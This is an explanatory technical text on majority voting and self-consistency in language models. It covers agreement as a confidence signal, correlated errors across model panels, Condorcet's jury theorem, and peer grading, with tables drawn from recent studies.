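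Voting can raise a model's average score while lowering its chance of success on most problems. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Taking a vote instead of a single answer reduced Qwen2.5-7B's chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions and Llama-3-8B's on 65.7%. Qwen's average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%.

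The two results are compatible because the gains and losses differ in size. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and picks one wrong option more often, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If it is correct 40% of the time and its wrong answers are evenly split, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 60 points. The models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so voting should do harm on fewer questions when a model is good at the subject.

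### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

The share of samples that give the winning answer seems like a natural measure of confidence. Wang and colleagues found that it was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model can't answer the question reliably.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on a much larger scale with harder questions. For a graduate computer science course, 53 participants ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. They drew 50 samples each time, 265,000 in all. Several people ran many of the same questions, so Ding could see whether an error recurred.

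Ding calculated the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct, separately for each combination of model, prompt and test. A correlation of zero would mean that agreement did not tend to be higher for correct answers. The correlations ranged from 0.20, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, to 0.59, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. These correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.6 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

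The table shows the results for GPQA. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Majority answer wrong | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

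When agreement was below 80%, every model was wrong about two thirds of the time. At higher agreement, error rates varied much more between models. GPT-4.1's estimated chance of error was 48% when at least 40 of the 50 samples agreed, compared with 52% overall. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement of the three models on GPQA but was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1 mini.

Many of these errors were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's repeated answers showed high agreement on a wrong option. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35%, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. A model biased toward a particular letter can choose it 50 times regardless of that option's content.

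Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation was also lower for Opus, at 0.44 compared with 0.74 for Sonnet. Opus was slightly less accurate overall (58% compared with 63%), but the difference was only two questions. Errors also overlapped between providers, which matters for votes among different models. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance.

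The study has several weaknesses. The participants wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which exact version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found higher agreement in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1 mini, though this time the two models were equally accurate. The Claude check was small, and Ding could not control how randomly those models sampled. A few GPQA questions may also have a wrong answer key, which would make a correct unanimous answer look like a confident error. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is not a reasoning model, so the 48% should not be applied to current models.

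### More agreement without more accuracy

A model can become more consistent while its most common answer stays the same. The second model in the pencil example writes 25 in 45% of its attempts and the correct answer, 27, in 30%. If each of its other answers has a share of 1%, and training squares every share and rescales them to total 100%, 25 rises to about 69%, 27 stays at about 30%, and the other answers almost disappear. Agreement rises by 24 points, but a single attempt is right about as often as before and the vote is still wrong.

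Ding suggests that the training that models receive after learning from text may have a similar effect, but did not test this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during training that rewarded correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its accuracy improved, but its calibration got worse because it became more confident in wrong answers. Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that varied between samples became much rarer as Qwen2.5 and Llama models grew, while errors that a model repeated every time stayed about as common or increased slightly.

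Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, addresses part of what Ding left open about reasoning models. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so Althoubi compared the two modes in the same model, with eight samples per problem. In all ten comparisons (two models on five tests), reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it raised the probability of a match from 0.30 to 0.49.

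That makes a wrong answer harder to outvote, but reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% across the ten comparisons. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones better than Ding's weakest results would suggest. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 for Qwen3-8B and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four tests. All four figures were slightly higher with reasoning off. Much of the difference from Ding's results probably comes from the questions. MATH-500 mixes easy problems with hard ones, and the easy ones tend to get unanimous, correct answers.

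GPQA is also harder for any confidence signal because some correct answers are guesses. Gemma-3-12B, a model without this kind of reasoning, was right on 39% of its GPQA answers, and Althoubi estimates that about half of those were lucky guesses. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.61. Even the best possible signal would reach only about 0.74, because no signal based on the model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

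### When agreement is still useful

Agreement is a good guide to when to stop sampling, because that only requires knowing which answer will win. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common stopping rule. If the two leading answers have *v*₁ and *v*₂ votes, the rule starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely and then calculates the probability that the leader's true share is above one half:

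$$P(\theta > 0.5), \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

With four votes to none, the probability that the leading answer would win a longer vote is 97%, so a rule that requires 95% stops there. With five votes to one, it is 94%, so sampling continues. The second pencil model could easily answer 25 four times in a row, and the rule would also stop then, because it doesn't estimate whether the answer is correct.

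In Ding's data, stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples on average than always drawing 50, with the same error rate. Bahuguna accepted an answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed and otherwise took a 64-sample vote. This rule saved 37% of the samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 29% for Llama-3-8B, with almost no change in accuracy, but it did not avoid the questions on which voting does harm.

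Agreement can also help decide when to withhold an answer. If GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first, had answered only when agreement reached 80%, it would have answered 59% of the time, and its error rate would have fallen from 42% to 28%. The same rule would have done little for GPT-4.1. Anyone using such a threshold should therefore measure the error rate above it on a sample of questions with known answers, for the same model and the same kind of question. Althoubi found that thresholds set on one model family did not carry over well to another, even when the ranking of answers did.

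Passing low-agreement questions to a larger model is riskier. In a simulation on Ding's GPQA data, a system that started with a cheap model and passed uncertain questions to larger ones was right at most 36% of the time, compared with 40% for always using GPT-4.1 mini. The hardest questions went to GPT-4.1, whose answers to them were more consistent but no more accurate.

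## Voting among different models

More answers from one model will not correct a mistake it usually makes, such as answering 25 dollars for the pencils. Other models might account for the shop selling only whole packs, so a panel of models with one vote each could outvote the mistake. This works only if the models tend to make mistakes on different problems, or at least give different wrong answers.

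### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for such panels in 1785. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same probability of picking the correct one, greater than one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At 40% accuracy per voter, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

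Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound on how fast a panel of *n* voters improves:

$$P(\text{majority is right}) \ge 1 - e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

The guarantee depends on the square of the gap between the voters' accuracy and 50%, so voters who are right 55% of the time need four times as many votes as voters who are right 60% of the time to reach the same guarantee.

Language models' errors are not independent, which limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on determining the outcomes of prediction market questions. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong.

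### Counting effective votes

Researchers usually measure shared errors with a correlation, φ. It is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. If φ is the average over all pairs in a panel of *k* models, then

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges with φ = 0.391, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/φ, which is 2.56 here, so a thousand more judges with the same correlation would add less than half a vote.

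The formula comes from the statistics of averages. The share of correct votes varies from question to question, and varies less in a larger panel of independent voters. With the nine correlated judges, the share varies as much as it would with 2.18 independent voters of the same accuracy. This number describes the spread of the votes, which doesn't determine how often the majority is right.

Two imaginary panels show the difference. In both, a single model is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, and φ is 0.12.

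| Panel | Easier questions | Harder questions | Majority of nine is right | Very large majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half of all questions, each model right 90% of the time | The other half, each model right 60% of the time | 87% | 100% |
| B | 90% of all questions, each model right 80% of the time | The other 10%, each model right 30% of the time | 89% | 90% |

Panel A eventually answers every question correctly because its members are right more than half the time, even on the harder questions. Panel B never gets the hardest tenth right because its members usually choose the wrong answer on those questions.

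Aksu proves this in general. Let *S* stand for everything the models share that affects their answer to a question, such as a common source or a misleading phrase in the problem, and let *p*(*S*) be each model's chance of being right under those circumstances. If *p*(*S*) is never exactly one half and the models' remaining errors are independent, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P(\text{majority is wrong}) = P\!\left(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

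A large panel's majority vote fails on exactly the questions where shared circumstances make a typical member more likely to be wrong than right. If the members' errors are correlated but each member is still more likely to be right than wrong, adding members still improves the vote's accuracy, but more slowly.

### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was language inference, not mathematics. A judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their most common label counted as correct.

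The judges were right 68% of the time on average. With only two labels, a majority of nine independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 87% of the time. With three labels, the wrong votes can split, and Kohli's simulation of independent judges gave about 94%. The real panel scored 72.0%, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On 51 pairs, all nine judges were wrong, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

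Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed, since the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the 319 pairs on which it was unanimous. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy on other labeled pairs raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became more correlated and the panel's score fell to 69.2%.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most of the labellers rejected. That can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses to a request.

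Using models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from two different families. The correlation was highest between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

### Shared wrong answers and the best member

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors across more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

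Models can easily make the same error more often than they would by choosing at random, since test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. But matching errors make a vote less reliable whatever causes them.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares the models' vote with the best single model and also includes the four tests from Kohli's study.

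| Panel and task | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models, language inference (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 9 models, language inference (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| 9 models, choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| 9 models, choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Their 15 models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%. The vote scored about ten points above that average and beat 11 of the models. It lost to the best model partly because that model had only one of the 15 votes and many of the others were much weaker.

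Whether to compare the vote with the best model or with a randomly chosen one depends on what the user knows. A user with enough marked questions to identify the best model should usually just use that model. Voting is safer than picking a model at random when there is no answer key to show which is best. Choosing the best model after seeing the scores also slightly overstates its accuracy, because when scores are close, the top model's lead is partly luck.

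### Models that solve the problem first

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a panel of models that solve each problem themselves instead of judging a solution. Qwen3-235B first wrote 12 solutions to each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the same problem once each, without seeing those solutions or one another's work. The method chose the Qwen solution whose answer matched the most panel members' answers, and broke ties in favor of the answer Qwen had given most often.

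Liu compared this with two methods that use Qwen alone: self-consistency and having Qwen score its own 12 solutions. All three methods chose from the same solutions, so none had better solutions to choose from. The last row shows how often at least one of the 12 was correct.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen scores its own solutions | 30.0% | 33.3% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
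| Self-consistency | 36.7% | 33.3% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Vote of the panel | 56.7% | 40.0% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 56.7% | 43.3% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel chose a correct solution whenever there was one. The test has only 30 problems, so the scores of 56.7% and 36.7% mean 17 and 11 problems solved. AceMath-72B, a model that scores solutions, also chose correct solutions to all 17. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but was measured on 674 problems.

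The method also works for programs, which rarely match line by line. Liu ran the models' programs on the same inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if their outputs matched. When all four models' programs agreed, the chosen program passed the hidden tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they did not. Overall, the chosen program was correct on 90.9% of the problems, slightly below the best single model's 93.3%.

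### A formula for unanimous mistakes

Liu also derives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. No check based on agreement can detect these cases, because the panel looks as confident as it ever does. The formula uses three measurements:

- *a*, the average accuracy of the members
- ρ, the correlation between their errors (the same quantity as φ above)
- *s*, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the common wrong answer and not one of its own

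In the model behind the formula, each problem has its own difficulty, which all the members share. This makes their errors correlated, because they all do worse on hard problems. A member that gets the problem wrong then gives the common wrong answer with probability *s*. For *M* members, the chance that all of them give it is

$$\text{shared-error floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)c+j}{c+j}, \qquad c=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

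For three models with *a* = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, the value of *c* is 2.33. The first model is wrong 30% of the time, the second is wrong 51% of the time when the first is wrong, and the third is wrong 62% of the time when both others are wrong. Multiplying these three factors shows that all three models are wrong on 9.5% of problems. When all three are wrong, the chance that they all give the common wrong answer is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the floor is about 1.2%. With independent errors, the floor would be 0.3³ × 0.5³, or 0.34%.

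The same model predicts how often the vote is right. Across seven tests, its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest errors were on the two AIME tests, where the predictions were 6 and 10 points too high. Liu attributes these errors to the small samples and the simplified treatment of difficulty. The formula also counts every tie that includes the correct answer as a win, which would matter most on hard problems, where few members are right. Measuring *a*, ρ and *s* takes a few hundred problems with known answers, although the vote itself needs none.

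The table shows what happened when the panel, now including Qwen, answered the problems directly.

| Test | Vote is right | All four agree | Right when all four agree | All four give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
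| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu describes the floor as near zero on mathematics. That fits AIME and MATH-500, but the floor was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA's science questions. On GSM8K, about half of the vote's mistakes were unanimous, though some of these may be errors in the answer key.

On six GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct, but the marking program failed to recognise them. On a third question, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. The models seem to have learned the same textbook convention, and more votes from models that follow it would not change the answer.

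Stopping early when models agree can also save computation. In one version, two models answer every problem, and the other two join only if the first two disagree. This matched the full four-model panel's accuracy on all five tests where Liu tried it. It used an average of 2.2 answers per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

### How much of the gain comes from stronger members

The vote in the fixed-pool experiment drew on models that may be better at mathematics than Qwen, an advantage unrelated to whether the models make different errors. When Liu repeated the experiment with 12 solutions by DeepSeek, self-consistency scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for Qwen. A panel that includes DeepSeek should therefore beat Qwen alone even if the vote adds nothing.

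When the models answered directly, four voting together scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, only two problems more than DeepSeek's 63.3% from its own repeated answers. Some members contributed much more than others, since removing Claude or Kimi lowered the panel's score to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Liu acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

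Strength is probably not the whole explanation, however. In a separate test, Liu compared mixed panels with panels made of repeated answers from a single model, averaging over the same four models so that the average accuracy was equal. On AIME 2024, the mixed panels did better by 13 points with two votes, 17 with three and 12.5 with four. With DeepSeek's solutions as the fixed pool, the panel also raised accuracy from 63.3% to 83.3%, as large a gain as with Qwen's. But on AIME 2025 and GPQA, the advantage of mixed panels at equal average accuracy was only −0.8 to 3.6 points. The evidence that panels benefit from models making different errors, and not just from stronger models, therefore comes mainly from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

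In the matched test on AIME 2024, agreement within a mixed panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement among one model's repeated answers, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. A mixed panel may therefore choose better answers but give a poorer indication of which ones to trust.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Errors were more correlated across different model families in Liu's study than in Kohli's, with an average correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.391. By the formula for effective votes, Liu's four models were equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes.

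The correlation measures whether two models are wrong on the same question, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree. On an AIME problem, one may answer 112 and the other 340, so their votes go to different answers. The table applies Liu's model to nine imaginary language models, with *a* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3 in every row and ties broken at random.

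| Wrong answers | *s* | Effective votes | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match, as with yes-or-no verdicts | 1 | 2.6 | 76% |
| Match the common error half the time | 0.5 | 2.6 | 86% |
| Never match | 0 | 2.6 | 95% |

For the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between models, a vote can be barely more accurate than a single model or nearly always right. The correct answer only has to get more votes than the most popular wrong answer, as in self-consistency. If wrong answers never match, two correct votes out of nine are enough to win, and Condorcet's threshold of one half no longer applies.

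The pessimistic studies used tasks that allow few different wrong answers. The tests of Kohli and of Manrique and colleagues had two to four options. These studies also compared the vote with the best single model in the group, whereas Liu mainly compared it with a model that was not the strongest. Both differences make their results look worse than Liu's.

Numerical answers do not always differ, as the three answers of 25 dollars in the pencil problem show. They differ most on problems where many different mistakes are possible and none is especially likely.

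### Problems that every model gets wrong

A vote also fails when no member has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to derive an upper limit on a panel's accuracy. If β is the share of problems that every member gets wrong, then any method that returns one of the members' answers, whether by voting, weighted voting or picking a model for each question, can be right on at most 1 − β of the problems.

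The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine β, because it does not measure how errors coincide across the whole panel. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate based on the pairwise correlations gave 2.1%.

Marking errors may account for some of those 17 problems. In Liu's study, Qwen3-235B alone produced a correct answer to all but 7 of the 500 MATH-500 problems in 12 attempts, so Liu's marking program accepted a solution to at least 10 of the 17. It is unlikely that 67 models, some stronger than Qwen, all failed on these, so Chen's program probably rejected some correct answers written in a different form.

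Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro in Chen's test, but the panel that included it scored 45.8% in Liu's. Different samples of questions can't account for a gap that large, so something in Liu's set-up, perhaps the prompt or the way the program extracted answers, must have lowered the scores. Models working normally might make fewer errors for a vote to correct.

Chen also measured how much a panel could improve on its best member. On a mixture of mostly easy tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of questions, so choosing among the models' answers could add at most 4.4 points. Programs trained to predict the best model for each question gained almost nothing. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

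The question format also affects this ceiling. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions make β look smaller, just as they inflate a single model's coverage. When Chen asked GPQA questions without the options, no model got the right answer on 12.7% of them. Removing the options can therefore reduce the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, even though it lets the wrong answers vary more.

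### Voting on verdicts

A panel that reads a solution and votes "correct" or "incorrect" is in the least favourable row of the table above, because all wrong verdicts match. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the smallest such panel, two models that judge the same true-or-false claims. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

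$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering the share of false claims each model accepts to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Making the judges more accurate can therefore help more than making their errors less correlated.

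Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models. Most of their comparisons used probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers instead, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false on three of the datasets, and less than 3% were false on a set of simple factual statements.

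Li and Hai (2026) tested larger panels in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected verdicts from 28 models on four tasks, including 400 solutions to GSM8K problems, half of which contained a planted arithmetic error. They measured shared errors by latent correlation, the correlation between hidden scores assumed to underlie the models' yes-or-no votes. It averaged about 0.6 for pairs of open models from different families. If each model is right half the time, that corresponds to φ = 0.41, close to Kohli's figure.

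In their model, if each judge is right with probability *p* and the latent correlation is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for a single judge. Unlimited votes would remove less than a third of the errors.

These estimates come mainly from one-word verdicts. Many small models were close to guessing on the mathematics task, which made their correlations hard to estimate. When the strongest models reasoned before giving a verdict, their correlations on fact checking and common misconceptions changed so little that the difference could be due to chance.

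Instead of a simple majority, a panel of nine judges can require seven approvals if accepting a wrong solution is worse than missing a correct one, or only three if the reverse is true. Li and Hai used half of the examples to choose the number of approvals required and the other half to measure the average penalty for mistakes. Choosing the threshold based on the penalties, while treating the judges as independent, reduced the average penalty by 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlations between the judges reduced it by another 3% of the original penalty.

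Requiring unanimity is not always the safest rule. Suppose nine judges each approve a correct solution 80% of the time, independently. Of the wrong solutions, 95% have a visible error, and each judge approves these only 10% of the time. The other 5% have a hidden flaw that every judge misses. If half of all solutions are correct, a solution with exactly eight approvals is almost certainly correct, but one with all nine has only a 73% chance of being correct, because correct solutions usually lose a vote or two by accident and solutions with the hidden flaw never do.

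Li and Hai show that this reversal can happen when judges' errors are more correlated on wrong solutions than on correct ones. Among the open models they measured, the two average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.58, so the reversal may be uncommon. But some pairs of models shared more errors on false claims than on true ones, particularly in fact checking and on questions about common misconceptions.

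## Models that read and grade one another's solutions

Peer grading can select a correct answer that few models reached, but in the pencil problem the three models that answered 25 dollars are also graders. The result may depend on whether any of them marks as correct a solution that explains that pencils must be bought in whole packs.

### How peer grading works

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, ran the procedure with 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro:

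1. Every model answers every question.
2. A program removes the models' names and shuffles the answers.
3. Every model gives every answer a mark from 1 to 10, with a short reason.
4. The program discards the marks that models gave their own answers and averages the rest.

These precautions matter because most models marked their own answers higher than their peers did, and showing the names raised some models' marks and lowered others'. When the order was fixed, the first answer received 0.39 points more than it did after shuffling, but the same model always came first, so position may not be the only reason. Some models were much harsher graders than others, though correcting for this hardly changed the final ranking. Even when self-marks are discarded, a model can still rise in the ranking by giving other models low marks.

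Graders can also compare answers in pairs. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) showed each reviewer two answers, in both orders, and asked which was better. A model's score is its win rate, with a tie counting as half a win.

### Giving stronger models more say

A plain average gives a poor grader as much influence as a good one. Li and colleagues assume that models that write better answers also judge better, so they give a reviewer more weight when its own answers win more often. If reviewer *r* has weight α and gives contestant *c* a win rate *W*, then

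$$\text{score}_c = \sum_r \alpha_r W_r^c$$

All reviewers start with the same weight. After each round, the program rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, divides them by their total, and uses the results as the next round's weights. It repeats this until the scores settle. Li and colleagues compare the method to PageRank, which gives a link more weight when it comes from an important web page.

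Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, make the same assumption but search for the weights that correlate most closely with the scores they produce. They also remove the lowest-scoring reviewers until 60% are gone. To test the assumption, they compared peer rankings of 15 models, mostly from 2023, with rankings by human raters. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

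| Reviewer weights | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest models count most | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All models count equally | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Strongest models count most | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Weights found by PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

For the first and third rows, Ning and colleagues set the weights from the human ranking itself. Even with that information, giving strong models more weight improved on equal weights by only 0.01 to 0.02, which only weakly supports the assumption. PiCO's own weights did much better, perhaps because they reduced the influence of poor reviewers more. All three datasets record which chatbot answers people preferred, so the experiment doesn't show that the weighting finds correct solutions.

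The weighting is also circular, because models that reviewers score highly get more weight as reviewers. Suppose a test consists entirely of problems like the pencil one. Models A, B and C never round up to whole packs, while D and E always do. Each reviewer prefers answers that match its own and calls a tie when both or neither do. With equal weights, A, B and C each score 0.55, and D and E each score 0.425. Rescaling gives A, B and C a third of the weight each and leaves D and E with none. In the next round the scores are 0.75 and 0.125, and after that nothing changes. The wrong method started with three of five equal votes and now has all the weight, so D and E can no longer correct it.

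Leaving out self-reviews would not help here, because B and C still support A. In Li and colleagues' tests, leaving them out made the results worse. The weighting works best when reviewers make different mistakes, but judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.

### A perfect ranking with wrong winners

Peer marks can help determine which model is best overall or which of several solutions to one problem is correct. Good evidence for the first use is often much weaker evidence for the second.

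The evidence that models can rank one another by peer grading is fairly strong. Margalit and colleagues had their 12 models grade answers to 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and to 611 of the harder GSM8K problems. Models' average marks from their peers correlated with their accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.87 on GSM8K. The marks that models gave themselves correlated less strongly with accuracy, at 0.54 on TruthfulQA. Each correlation is based on only 12 models, most of which had similar, high scores on GSM8K.

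Averages hide many grading mistakes. A model's average on TruthfulQA comes from 2,904 marks, 11 for each of 264 answers, so random errors largely cancel. Errors that all graders share don't change the ranking if they benefit every model about equally. Neither effect helps when choosing a solution to a single problem.

The following example has three models, 100 problems and graders that all give the same scores. Half of the problems are ordinary, and half contain a trap like the one with the pencil packs. The graders give 8 to a correct solution and 3 to one with a visible error. They give 9 to a solution that falls into the trap, because it is short and its arithmetic is right.

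| Model | Ordinary problems solved, of 50 | Trap problems solved, of 50 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 8.3 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 7.9 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 7.5 |

The marks rank the models perfectly, and their correlation with accuracy is exactly 1. On the ordinary problems, A's solution always earns the top mark or shares it with another correct one. But on every trap problem, C's solution is wrong and gets the top mark, a 9. Choosing the top-marked solution therefore gives a correct answer on 50 of the 100 problems, while always using A's solution would give one on 70.

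Margalit and colleagues also checked marks on individual answers to questions the models had written themselves. Across 540 answers to 45 questions, the correlation between the average peer mark and one researcher's mark was 0.52. The correlation might be higher if the answers had varied more in quality, since the researcher gave about 90% of them at least 7. Of the 57 answers that scored lower, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events, which the grading models could not look up.

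### Choosing solutions to mathematics problems

Chen and colleagues tested selection directly with LLM-PeerReview, their peer-scoring method, with and without extra weight for graders that seem reliable. Four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each wrote one solution to each of 400 GSM8K problems and 400 MATH problems. Each model's score for its own solution also counted.

| How the solution was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
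|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% | 52.2% |
| Always from the best model, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.5% | 69.3% |
| Text most similar to the other solutions | 86.8% | 61.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a majority vote | 91.8% | 47.3% |
| Highest average peer score | 92.7% | 69.5% |
| Highest weighted peer score | 93.0% | 71.0% |

On MATH, peer grading scored 17 points higher than a random choice but only 0.2 points higher than the best model, a difference of about one problem in 400. The weighted version beat the best model by about seven problems. Peer grading is still useful when nobody knows which model is best, but the gains over the best model are small given that every model has to grade every solution.

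Chen and colleagues did not test a plain count of final answers, so their results can't show whether reading solutions works better than voting. The two closest methods in the table, text similarity and debate, both differ from a plain vote. Two solutions can reach the same number in different words, which lowers their similarity, and a debate can change the answers before the vote.

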